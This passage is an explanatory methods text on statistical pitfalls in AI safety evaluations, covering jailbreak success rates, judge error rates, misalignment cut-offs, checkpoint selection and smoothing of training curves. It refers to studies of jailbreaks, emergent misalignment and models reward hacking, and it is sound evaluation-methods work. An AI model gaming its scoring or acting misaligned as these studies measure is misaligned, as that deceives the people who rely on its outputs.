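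They then checked the ten "political activities" prompts against the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. Answering one of the prompts would clearly break the policy, and answering two others clearly would not. The other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model could do something without asking it to do it. For example, one asked if the model could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups. Llama 3 replied as if the question were about marketing, saying it could help but needed more details.

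The one clear violation was a request for ways to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it. A model that refused only this prompt and answered the other nine could get an attack success rate of 90% without any clear violation. Chu and colleagues reported a rate of over 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category as evidence that jailbreaks bypass OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. But their detailed audit covers only ten prompts, and another reader might classify some of the borderline cases differently.

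Mislabeled prompts can make a comparison unfair even when both conditions use the same ones. Suppose 20 of 100 prompts labeled harmful are harmless, and the test measures the share of prompts each model answers. A model that refuses only the 80 harmful prompts scores 20%, while a model that refuses everything scores 0% and looks safer. Testers can avoid this by checking each prompt against a written policy before they see any results, and by measuring how often each model refuses harmless requests.

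For comparisons between companies, Beyer and colleagues recommend prompts that most or all developers would consider harmful. AdvBench, a widely used set, includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places. StrongREJECT instead bases its prompts on rules that several companies share. This makes comparisons fairer, but it leaves out areas where policies differ, such as political campaigning. In those areas, testers can measure how well each model follows its own developer's policy, but the scores do not show which model is safer by a common standard.

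## Different judges, filters and answer lengths

After both arms have answered the same prompts under the same settings, a judge still has to turn the answers into scores. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly harmful answers that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If a fraction $\alpha$ of a model's answers is truly harmful, the expected score with one answer per prompt is

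$$E(S) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that using the same judge for both arms is not enough to make their scores comparable. In their example, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet the scores differ by 14 points. The error rates in the table follow from their figures.

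| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful answers | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Expected score | 46% | 60% |

The judge flags B's answers more readily, so it misses fewer harmful answers but wrongly flags more harmless ones. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because the two effects offset each other.

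If the judge's error rates are the same in both arms, the expected gap is $(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)$. With a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6, but the order of the arms stays the same. Error rates that differ between arms can produce a gap when there is no true gap, and this matters most when harm is rare. Suppose two models each give harmful answers 1% of the time and the judge catches 90% of those answers. If its false positive rate is 1% for one model and 3% for the other, the measured harm rates are 1.9% and 3.9%, so the second model appears about twice as harmful.

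Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also suspect that attacks which append nonsense text to a request can confuse the target model, causing it to give rambling answers that judges wrongly flag as harmful. These errors would inflate the attack's measured success rate.

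### Two common judges on the same answers

Beyer and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge changes attack success rates. They ran ten attacks on 25 models, using 300 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts. Two widely used judges, HarmBench's classifier (based on Llama 2 13B) and StrongREJECT's (based on the smaller Gemma 2B), then scored the same 5,269,564 answers. The resulting success rates differed by up to 25% for specific attacks and up to 24% across models. The size of the disagreement varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B.

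StrongREJECT's judge consistently gave lower success rates, as expected from its stricter definition of success. The size of the difference depended on the attack and the model, so the choice of judge can change which attack or model ranks higher. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was more accurate. It also counted an attack as successful if any attempt was judged successful, which lets false positives accumulate.

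Human labels exist for the earlier comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT. Claude's share of safe answers was 11.1 points lower under the automated judge than under the human labels, while o1's was 4.5 points lower. The difference between these two errors accounts for 6.6 points of the 8.6-point gap between the models.

Beyer and colleagues advise researchers to check by hand, on about 100 answers, that the judge still works for each new attack or defence. A sample this size can show that a judge is very inaccurate on a new method, but it can't reliably detect a difference of a few points. If 20 of 100 flagged answers are harmless, the 95% interval for the share of false flags runs from 13% to 29%.

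If only 3% of a model's answers are harmful, a random sample of 100 will contain about three harmful answers, too few to estimate the true positive rate. The team can do better by sampling flagged and unflagged answers separately, then weighting each group by its share of all answers.

### Correcting for measured errors

With known error rates, researchers can solve the formula for the true rate:

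$$\hat\alpha = \frac{S-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and corrects estimates of prevalence from imperfect tests. In the example, it gives $(46-16)/60$, or 50%, for system A and $(60-30)/60$, also 50%, for system B. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges, with error rates estimated from answers that people have also labelled. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

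$$\frac{\dfrac{S(1-S)}{n}+(1-\hat\alpha)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0}+\hat\alpha^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of answers the judge scores, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers with human labels.

Suppose people label 100 harmless and 100 harmful answers from each system, and the judge scores a very large number. The correction removes the false 14-point gap, but the 95% interval for the corrected gap extends 13 points to either side. With a judge this poor, the team would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and having people label a random sample of 200 answers from each system. The share of harmful answers in that sample has a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with almost 5 for the corrected score. If the judge had a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, the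 corrected score's standard error would be only 1.7 points.

A newer method, PPI++, starts from the share estimated from human labels and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found in simulations that PPI++ works better with poor judges than the Rogan–Gladen correction does.

Labelling answers from only one system would halve the work, but it can make the comparison worse. If the team applied system A's error rates to both systems, B's corrected rate would be $(60-16)/60$, or 73%. The false gap would grow from 14 points to 23, because the correction divides any mismatch by $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$.

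Fiedler found a case where this reversed the result. The test compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, with judges deciding whether each answer was correct. For one judge, $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than guessing. A correction that used the same error rates for both models estimated, with high confidence, a negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive.

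Lee and colleagues show that a judge's measured error rates apply to new data if its verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. Fiedler's biology results and the Claude 2.1 case show that this condition can fail between models. Researchers therefore need human labels from both arms, at least until they have shown that the error rates match.

### Cut-offs on a judge's scale

Many judges give a number rather than a verdict, so the result also depends on a cut-off. In research on emergent misalignment, a judge usually rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), who discovered emergent misalignment, counted an answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was at least 50, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

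A measured misalignment rate can depend heavily on whether scores exactly at the cut-off count as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, rescored the same answers from a model fine-tuned on a legal dataset. The misalignment rate was 26.9% when only scores below 30 counted as misaligned and 42.0% when scores of exactly 30 counted too. Judges tend to give certain scores, so many answers can fall exactly on the cut-off. (Nadaf's judge used only about ten different alignment scores.) When each answer's score was instead an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, the rate was 32.7% under both rules.

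Changing the judge had a similar effect. On answers from a model trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences, the rate was 3.7% with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 8.0% with GPT-5 mini, using the same cut-off. Also counting scores of exactly 30 raised the GPT-5 mini rate to 12.9%.

Rankings within one study can be more stable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used two judges from different companies, and both ranked all eight models in the same order. This agreement gives some support to comparisons that use one judge and one cut-off throughout, but not to comparisons of rates from two papers.

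### Answers removed before scoring

Researchers score coherence because badly damaged models sometimes produce nonsense, which a judge may rate as misaligned. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives this reason for its filter. But removing answers also changes the denominator of the misalignment score, as the next example shows with two models that each give 1,000 answers.

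| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent and misaligned | 50 | 50 |
| Coherent and aligned | 900 | 450 |
| Incoherent | 50 | 500 |
| Misaligned share of all answers | 5% | 5% |
| Misaligned share of coherent answers | 5.3% | 10% |

The share of all answers that are coherent and misaligned shows how often a user would receive such an answer. The share of coherent answers that are misaligned is meant to separate misalignment from a loss of ability, but it can fail. Suppose half the prompts never produce misaligned answers and the other half produce them 10% of the time. If a model becomes incoherent on the first half and changes in no other way, the misaligned share of its coherent answers rises from 5% to 10%.

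Gupta and colleagues report enough detail to calculate both shares. They drew 1,200 answers from each of two models fine-tuned on odd but harmless data.

| Training data | Coherent answers | Misaligned answers | Share of coherent answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular aesthetic preferences | 918 | 54 | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Harmless answers with a scatological theme | 1,039 | 47 | 4.5% | 3.9% |

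The gap between the models is 1.4 points with the first denominator and 0.6 with the second, so more than half of the larger gap comes from the unequal number of removed answers.

Other studies of emergent misalignment use different filters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) requires a coherence score of at least 70, while *Semantic Containment* requires more than 50. Nadaf keeps the coherence rule but reports misaligned answers as a share of all judged answers. Rates from these papers are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model.

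*Conditional misalignment* also removes answers that consist of code and answers without a numerical alignment score, including refusals. One of its test conditions tells the model to format its answer as a Python string, so the filter could remove more answers there than under the standard prompts. The paper reports a misalignment rate of 22.3% for one GPT-4o model in that condition but doesn't give the number of removed answers alongside it. The rate under the standard prompts stayed below 0.4%, and a moderate difference in removals could not explain a gap that large. Readers would need the counts to tell whether removals explain a smaller gap.

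*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* gives more detail about the answers it removed. After fine-tuning, the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B but by only 0.1 for Qwen3.8-27B. The paper warns that the remaining answers may be a skewed sample, so it recalculated the results using only items with a score in both arms, and its conclusions held. Recalculating this way would also catch the problem in the example with the harmless half of the prompts, because those prompts would drop out of both arms.

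Leaving refusals out of a score can make a model look more harmful after safety training, even when it gives fewer harmful answers. Suppose a model responds to 1,000 harmful requests with 300 harmful answers, 200 refusals and 500 other safe answers before training. After training, it gives 100 harmful answers, 800 refusals and 100 other safe answers. Harmful answers fall by two thirds, but their share of the responses that aren't refusals rises from 37.5% to 50%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* keeps refusals in the denominator when refusing is the right response, and leaves them out when the test compares an answer with known facts.

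A fixed denominator avoids these shifts. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides by all 300 questions in each of its model-generated test sets, whatever the model returns. But a model that produces only nonsense then looks perfectly safe, as in the tests at very high temperatures. Reporting refusals, incoherent answers and unscorable answers separately for each arm solves both problems, because readers can then calculate whichever rate fits their claim.

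### Token limits and long answers

Most tests limit the number of tokens a model may write, and the same limit can affect two compared models differently. Suppose two models would each give harmful instructions on 20% of requests without a limit. One answers at once, while the other reasons at length first, so the limit cuts off 30% of its answers before any instructions appear. If harmful and harmless answers are cut off equally often, the second model scores 14%. A developer who compared a model before and after training it to reason could mistake this for a gain in safety.

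A short limit on answer length can also make a model look more dangerous. Beyer and colleagues note that a model may begin by agreeing to a harmful request and then give a safe response. A judge that sees only the opening may count the answer as harmful.

Excluding unfinished answers does not fully fix the problem, because they are rarely a random sample. Requests that need long explanations are more likely to hit the length limit, and they may also differ from other requests in how often they draw harmful content. It is safer to raise the limit until nearly all answers in both arms finish, and to report the share that do not.

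Studies share no common standard for answer length. Beyer and colleagues report that some studies fix the number of tokens the model writes, while others fix the number the judge reads. They favour judging the complete answer, up to where the model stops on its own, because that is what a user would see.

Complete answers can still differ in length, and the judge's error rate may depend on length. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that attack success rates fell as target models wrote more tokens, and consider length-dependent judging errors a plausible cause. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of short answers and 8% of long ones as harmful. If two models give no harmful answers, the one whose answers are 80% short would score 3.2% and the one whose answers are 80% long would score 6.8%. Measuring the judge's error rates separately for short and long answers would reveal this bias.

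### Judging both arms in one batch

A baseline's scores often come from an earlier test with an older judge or a different cut-off. If the researchers saved the baseline's answers, they can shuffle them with the new condition's answers, remove the model names, and score them all with one version of the judge. Beyer and colleagues point out that judging takes few resources compared with running attacks or training a defence.

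Hiding the models' names matters most for human judges, who may expect the newly trained model to be safer. It helps less when the judge is a language model that favours its own style of writing, because the style remains in the text. Using a second judge from another company can reveal this preference, and putting some answers into the batch twice shows how often each judge rates the same answer differently. If the team has only the baseline's old scores and not its answers, it has to run the baseline again.

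## Different evaluation cadences, checkpoint choices and smoothing

Studies of training often test several checkpoints and reduce the results to one number, such as the highest rate of harmful answers, the score of the best checkpoint or the step at which a behaviour began. Each of these numbers depends on the evaluation cadence, which is how often the team tests the model during training.

### Peaks and best checkpoints

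Imagine a model that gives harmful answers 10% of the time throughout training. Each test uses 200 prompts with one answer each, so a single reading has a standard error (SE) of 2.1 percentage points. If the noise follows a bell curve, the expected highest of $m$ readings is

$$E(\text{highest}) \approx p + c_m \cdot \mathrm{SE},$$

where $p$ is the true rate and $c_m$ is the expected largest of $m$ draws from a standard bell curve (1.16 for 5 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 2.25 for 50).

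| Tests during training | Expected peak, fresh prompts each time | Expected peak, same prompts each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 12.3% |
| 50 | 14.8% | 13.4% |

If a team tests one arm 5 times and the other 50 times on fresh prompts, the second arm's highest score will be about 2.3 points higher on average, even if the models are identical. Using more prompts per test shrinks this gap, unlike the gap between one-try and ten-try scores. With 20,000 prompts per test, the two arms' highest scores would differ by only 0.2 points on average.

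The last column assumes that half the variance comes from differences between prompts. Reusing the same prompts makes that part of the error identical in every test, so it can shift the whole curve up or down without making any one reading stand out. Only the variation in the sampled answers contributes to the peak.

The lowest reading is biased downward in the same way. In the example with fresh prompts, it would be about 7.5% over 5 tests and 5.2% over 50. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest reading and reports it could therefore claim to have nearly halved the harm, although that checkpoint is no safer than the rest. Testing it again on fresh prompts would give about 10%.

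Frequent testing can also find peaks that are real. If a behaviour appears for only 20 steps, testing every 100 steps has a one-in-five chance of catching it, while testing every 10 steps will fall within the episode at least once. If the team saved the checkpoint with the peak, repeating the test on it helps to distinguish a real episode from a chance high score.

*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) gives an example of choosing a checkpoint by its score. The developers of Smaug-Nemotron-3.5, a fine-tuned language model, tested four checkpoints on 67 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark for AI agents. They released step 100, which solved an average of 52.5 tasks over four runs, while step 75 solved 46 in a single run.

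The extra runs make the score for step 100 more precise, and they do not bias it if the team planned them in advance. If the team added them because step 100 scored highest on its first run, the average still includes that possibly lucky run. The difference of 6.5 tasks has a standard error of about four tasks if every task is equally difficult, and less if the model solves most tasks either always or never. This is moderate evidence that step 100 is better than step 75.

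For a second version of the model, the developers measured how far training had moved the weights and picked a checkpoint in the range that had worked for the first version. They did not use test scores to choose it, so a lucky score could not affect the choice and inflate the second version's result.

### Maximum scores in reinforcement learning

The best-documented cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Performance often rises and falls during training, so the best score can be well above the final one. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) noted in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that papers had begun to report the maximum reward reached within a fixed number of steps. They considered this inadequate for a fair comparison because many of the algorithms were unstable.

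*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) showed that a difference in how two algorithms were scored had reversed their published ranking. The benchmark was Atari 100k, on which algorithms learn each of 26 video games from two to three hours of play. An algorithm's usual score is its average over the last games of training or over games played afterwards. The developers of the algorithm CURL instead tested it ten times during training and reported the maximum, which they compared with the usual score of an older algorithm, DER.

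Agarwal and colleagues trained each algorithm 100 times on every game. DER scored far above CURL's reported result when they used CURL's scoring rule, and it also beat CURL when they scored both by performance after training. Changing the scoring rule made a larger difference than the true gap between the algorithms.

CURL's published score was an average over 20 training runs, more than most papers used at the time. The score was still biased upward because it used the maximum from each run, and averaging over more runs does not remove that bias. A safety study has the same problem if it trains with many seeds but picks each run's best checkpoint in only one arm.

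One defence of reporting the best of several runs is that a user could also train a program several times and keep the best copy. Agarwal and colleagues reply that the method is then "train $N$ times and keep the best", and the reported maximum is only a single observation of its performance. Researchers would have to repeat the whole procedure several times to measure that performance properly. A fair comparison would also let the baseline keep the best of $N$ runs.

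Whether to use the final score depends on the claim. In reinforcement learning, according to Henderson and colleagues, the average reward over all of training matters if the program does useful work while it learns. If training only serves to produce a finished program, researchers should test that program separately. For safety, the average over training would suit a system that keeps learning while people use it, and the final score would suit a model that a company releases once. The peak score is relevant if a company uses intermediate checkpoints internally, because a brief dangerous phase could then do damage.

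Even whole training curves can mislead when there are few runs. Henderson and colleagues trained the algorithm TRPO ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. Although this was an A/A test, the two average curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a statistical test over the curves gave $p = 0.0016$. A two-sided test that only ranks whole runs, like the earlier one with nine runs, could not give a p-value below 0.008 here, so the lower value depends on assumptions about the noise.

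### Rankings that change during training

Comparing both arms at the same training step may not be enough, because many training runs gradually lower the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, and scores can improve sharply as the rate falls. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Some of the optimizers' performance curves crossed several times as the learning rate fell, so a comparison partway through could give a different ranking from one at the end.

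The real differences between optimizers were small enough for the choice of checkpoint to matter. A well-tuned version of AdamW, the standard optimizer, needed up to 1.4 times as much data as the best alternatives to reach the same result with small models, and only about 1.1 times as much with the largest models tested. Early in training, the gaps tended to look larger than they turned out to be, and some were in the wrong direction, so Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only final checkpoints. The follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), found the same pattern with a new method called Hyperball, which started slightly behind the usual approach and overtook it as the learning rate fell.

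Two arms at the same step can also be at different points in their learning-rate schedules. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tested a way to prevent emergent misalignment by restraining certain internal features of a model during fine-tuning. The method worked for the standard single pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued for several passes. The learning rate fell steadily from $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$ to zero in the one-pass runs but stayed at $3.75 \times 10^{-5}$ in the longer runs.

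These two schedules have the same average learning rate over the first pass. By the end of that pass, however, the short run has stopped changing the model, while the long run is still making full-sized changes. A difference between the two checkpoints could therefore come from the schedule. *BLOCK-EM* draws no conclusion from that comparison. Its finding that misalignment returns comes from following the longer runs over time.

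Even the final checkpoint can give a noisy estimate. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training a language model on an artificial language first would help it learn a natural one. For one model with 500 million parameters, the extra stage appeared to raise the score on a grammar test by 2.93 points at step 10,000. Averaged over six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000, the effect was −0.28 points, and only two of the six favoured the extra stage.

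The problem was specific to the grammar test. On a broader set of tasks, the single checkpoint and the average agreed in direction for all 12 pairs of models and differed by a mean of only 0.54 points. The study therefore averages over checkpoints throughout, which appears to conflict with the advice to use only final ones.

The two approaches estimate different things. An average over the second half of training is less noisy, but it understates an effect that appears only near the end, as emergent misalignment often does. It could also hide the late reversals that Wen and colleagues found. For a claim about finished models, averaging a few checkpoints near the end is a reasonable compromise if the curve has levelled off. Otherwise, scoring several training runs at their final checkpoints gives better evidence, though it takes more compute.

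The best checkpoint can also depend on whether the model is fine-tuned afterwards. *No Second Run* (2026) tested a model's pretraining checkpoints both as they were and after a small amount of fine-tuning. Between two points in training, the average score fell from 61.41 to 60.76 without fine-tuning but rose from 66.22 to 66.83 with it. A team that chose checkpoints by their scores before safety training might therefore miss the ones that would score best after it.

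The early checkpoints in that study were poor at following instructions, so they received two passes of fine-tuning, while later ones received one. The researchers ranked the two groups separately. Combining them would have mixed the effect of the checkpoint with the effect of the extra pass.

### The time of onset

Alignment researchers may also want to know when a behaviour begins, for example when a model starts reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task. If the behaviour appears suddenly and every later test detects it, the first positive test comes half an interval late on average, which is 5 steps with a test every 10 steps and 50 steps with a test every 100. In an A/A comparison, reward hacking would therefore seem to start 45 steps later on average in the arm tested every 100 steps.

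False alarms widen the gap. If each test independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, then over 1,000 steps with no reward hacking, 10 tests produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time, and 100 tests more than 99% of the time. The arm with more tests therefore tends to get an earlier onset date whether or not the behaviour occurs.

Researchers can reduce false alarms by requiring two positive tests in a row. In this example, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 2% with 10 tests and 21% with 100. But the rule also adds a full interval to the delay, which becomes 15 steps in one arm and 150 in the other, so the difference in delay between the arms triples.

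If the rate of reward hacking rises slowly from zero, a test with 2,000 prompts will detect it earlier than one with 100. Two arms tested at the same cadence therefore also need the same number of prompts per test.

### Scan schedules in cancer trials

Cancer researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades. Many trials measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient dies or a scan shows that the tumour has grown. The tumour usually starts growing again between two scans, but the trial records the date of the later one. If two treatments are equally good and doctors scan one group every 6 weeks and the other every 12, progression-free survival appears about 3 weeks longer in the second group.

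*A New Source of Heterogeneity in Comparative and Translational Clinical Trials* illustrates this with patients whose tumours progress at the same time but are scanned on different dates. Their recorded survival times can differ by more than four to eight weeks. Some trials report benefits of a similar size, so a difference in scan schedules between the groups could account for those benefits on its own.

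Regulators therefore ask for equal schedules. The European Medicines Agency's *Appendix 1 to the guideline on the evaluation of anticancer medicinal products* (2012) states that the methods and frequency of tumour assessment should be the same in all arms, even if treatment cycles differ in length. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Trial Endpoints for the Approval of Cancer Drugs and Biologics* (2018) calls balanced timing "critical" for this kind of measure.

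Two arms with the same planned schedule may still be assessed at different rates. The European guidance warns that patients with more side effects or symptoms may get extra scans, which reveal progression earlier in their arm. Doctors who believe in the new treatment may also examine control patients more often. The guidance recommends keeping doctors unaware of who receives which treatment where possible, and reporting how well each arm kept to the schedule. A similar bias could arise in AI research if a team ran extra tests whenever one arm's training looked suspicious.

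The evidence from real trials is less clear than the arithmetic. Samaille, Moreau Bachelard and colleagues (2021) noted in *Impact of the timing of tumor assessments on median progression-free survival* that several simulations had suggested the bias but nobody had demonstrated it in the clinic. They looked for it in control groups that received no active treatment, where differences between drugs could not confound the result.

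*The frequency of assessment of progression in randomized oncology clinical trials* found that trials with less frequent scans tended to have longer progression-free survival. But doctors scan less often when they expect a cancer to grow slowly, so the schedule may not have caused the difference. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of progression or death between a trial's two groups, did not differ significantly with scan frequency. By contrast, *The Effect of Staging Intervals on Progression-Free Survival in Registration Studies* cites an earlier analysis of breast cancer trials in which shorter intervals between scans were associated with larger apparent benefits.

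One would expect a stable hazard ratio if both groups in each trial had the same schedule, because the delay then affects both and largely cancels. These analyses compare one trial with another, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the two groups within a trial have different schedules. For AI studies, they suggest that infrequent evaluation does limited harm to a comparison as long as both arms are evaluated on the same schedule. An onset step from one paper is still not comparable with one from another paper that tested more often.

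### Moving averages

Researchers often smooth a noisy training curve before they plot it or read an onset from it. (This is unrelated to the smoothing of small counts by adding half a failure.) A common choice is the exponential moving average,

$$s_t = \beta s_{t-1} + (1-\beta)x_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the new reading, $s_{t-1}$ is the previous smoothed value and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0.9$, each new value is 90% the old average and 10% the new reading.

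When the true rate rises steadily, the smoothed curve eventually lags it by $\beta/(1-\beta)$ evaluations, which is 9 at $\beta = 0.9$. Smoothing also reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$ of its original value, or 23% at the same $\beta$. Because the lag is a number of evaluations, its length in training steps depends on the cadence. At $\beta = 0.9$, it is 90 steps in an arm evaluated every 10 steps and 450 in an arm evaluated every 50.

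In a hypothetical example, two identical models are tested at different intervals while their rate of misaligned answers rises by one percentage point every 50 steps. The smoothed curve is 1.8 points too low for the model tested more often and 9 points too low for the other. At the same step, the curves would differ by 7.2 points, even with the same smoothing setting. More prompts per test would not reduce this gap.

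To give both arms the same lag of $L$ steps, researchers can set $\beta = L/(L+d)$, where $d$ is the number of steps between tests.

| Steps between tests | $\beta$ | Lag in steps | Noise that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 90 | 23% |
| 50 | 0.9 | 450 | 23% |
| 50 | 0.643 | 90 | 47% |

The approach in the last row removes the false gap between the curves but leaves the curve for the arm with fewer tests about twice as noisy. This difference in noise is real, because that arm has fewer readings in any stretch of training. It still affects comparisons of peaks, which tend to be higher in the noisier arm.

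Smoothing only one arm more heavily lowers its peak. In the earlier example with a constant 10% rate and 50 tests on fresh prompts, the expected peak is 14.8% without smoothing and at most about 11.1% with $\beta = 0.9$. A team that smoothed only the curve of its safety-trained model could therefore report a drop of nearly four percentage points in the peak even if the underlying rate had not changed.

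If the average starts at zero, it also understates the rate early in the curve. At $\beta = 0.9$, a constant rate of 10% appears as 6.5% after ten tests. Dividing each smoothed value by $1-\beta^t$, where $t$ is the number of tests so far, corrects this.

Averaging each reading with its neighbours on both sides avoids lag when the rate rises steadily, but it can make a sudden change appear too early. If tests run every 50 steps and each average covers five readings, the curve starts to rise 100 steps before the behaviour begins. Onsets read from this curve are not comparable with those read from an exponential moving average, which tend to be late.

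### Alignment studies that follow training

Alignment research seems to have no documented case of a result caused by differences between arms in evaluation cadence, checkpoint rule or smoothing. This is weak evidence that such results are rare, because readers can detect the mismatch only if a paper reports all three for each arm. Published studies do show that a reported onset can depend strongly on the rule that defines it.

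For the early-stopping results discussed earlier, Schreiber and Goldstein used the same cadence and selection rule for the models trained on secure and insecure code. They worked backwards from the final checkpoint and called the first one where the two models didn't differ significantly ($p \geq 0.05$) the safe checkpoint. The paper gives a spacing of five steps, but the safe steps it lists for the main test (8, 12, 24, 28, 32 and 36) are all multiples of four. The exact cadence is therefore uncertain, although this doesn't favour either model.

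Searching backwards for a safe checkpoint makes the result depend on the number of tests, because any test that misses misalignment after it has begun can make a misaligned checkpoint look safe. If each test has an independent 80% chance of detecting misalignment, at least one of four tests after onset will miss it 59% of the time, and at least one of 20 will do so 99% of the time. More frequent testing therefore tends to move the apparent safe checkpoint later and the first positive test earlier. Two papers that define onset in these two ways could report different onsets for the same training run.

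A significance threshold also makes larger effects appear to start sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared after 93% of the task learning in models trained to write insecure code, but after 38.6% in models trained to give reckless medical advice. They attribute this to the overlap between medical advice and the test's questions about harm. But medical training also produced significant misalignment in all 12 models, compared with 28% of the runs on code. A stronger effect crosses the threshold earlier even if both begin at the same time. Defining onset as a fixed difference, such as one point on the ten-point alignment scale, would make the two more comparable.

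A checkpoint can be unsafe even when a test finds no significant difference. Schreiber and Goldstein retested some of the early-stopped models with adversarial prompts, which are designed to provoke bad behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as the version trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version. Retesting the chosen checkpoint was therefore more informative than the result used to choose it.

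Taking a maximum can also bias a comparison of several runs. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reported the largest difference among pairs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. This difference shrank roughly as a power law as the sample grew. The largest of several differences would also follow a power law if they consisted only of noise, halving whenever the sample quadrupled.

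A warning sign inside the model could make onset dates less dependent on repeated tests of behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) looked for one in the size of the training updates and in the similarity of the model's added weights at different points in training. Some runs showed local changes, but these did not reliably coincide with the start of misalignment. In the same study, a few good examples at first seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers evened out a superficial difference in the training data, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The apparent speed of recovery therefore depended partly on the data, and matching the evaluation cadence would not have revealed this.

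### Making training curves comparable

If a team saved its checkpoints, the best solution is to run the missing tests so that both arms have readings at the same steps. Otherwise, it can drop the extra readings from the arm that was tested more often. If one arm was tested every 10 steps and the other every 50, the team keeps only the readings at steps 50, 100, 150 and so on, then recalculates every peak, onset and smoothed curve from them. If the cadences are 40 and 100 steps, the readings coincide only every 200 steps.

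Averaging each group of five readings instead of thinning them avoids discarding data, and it is fine for comparing average levels. But it creates a new mismatch when comparing peaks, because an average of five readings is less noisy than a single reading in the other arm.

When thinning is impractical, a team can report each onset as a range from the last negative test to the first positive one. If one arm's range is 200 to 300 and the other's is 240 to 250, the team cannot tell which onset came first. Using the midpoint of each range removes the average delay for a sudden onset, but not the effect of false alarms.

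The team should write down the checkpoint rule before anyone sees the results and use the same rule for both arms. "The final checkpoint" is the simplest rule. "The checkpoint with the best validation score" is also fair if both arms have the same number of candidates and the reported score comes from prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint. If one arm trained for longer, an equal evaluation cadence gives it more candidates, so the team also has to match the range of steps or the number of checkpoints.

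When teams smooth curves, they should give both arms the same lag in training steps and plot the raw readings behind the smoothed lines. The raw points show how often the team tested each arm and whether a peak comes from a single reading. Readers who have the underlying numbers can also apply their own smoothing to both arms.

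## Unequal tuning and prompting of the baseline

Researchers must choose settings for every method, such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data or the wording of a prompt. They often try many combinations for their own method but run the baseline (the older method or untrained model they compare it with) only once, at its default settings. They then compare the best of many scores with a single score, as a team does when it reports the best checkpoint in only one arm.

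Some configurations really are better than others. Suppose two safety training methods are equally good, and with either one the rate of harmful answers averages 20% across configurations, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A team tests 50 random configurations of the new method and one of the baseline, each on 400 fresh prompts, so each measured rate has a standard error of about 2 points.

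| | Baseline, one configuration | New method, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rate in the original test | 20% | 11.9% |
| Expected rate of the same model on new prompts | 20% | 14.4% |

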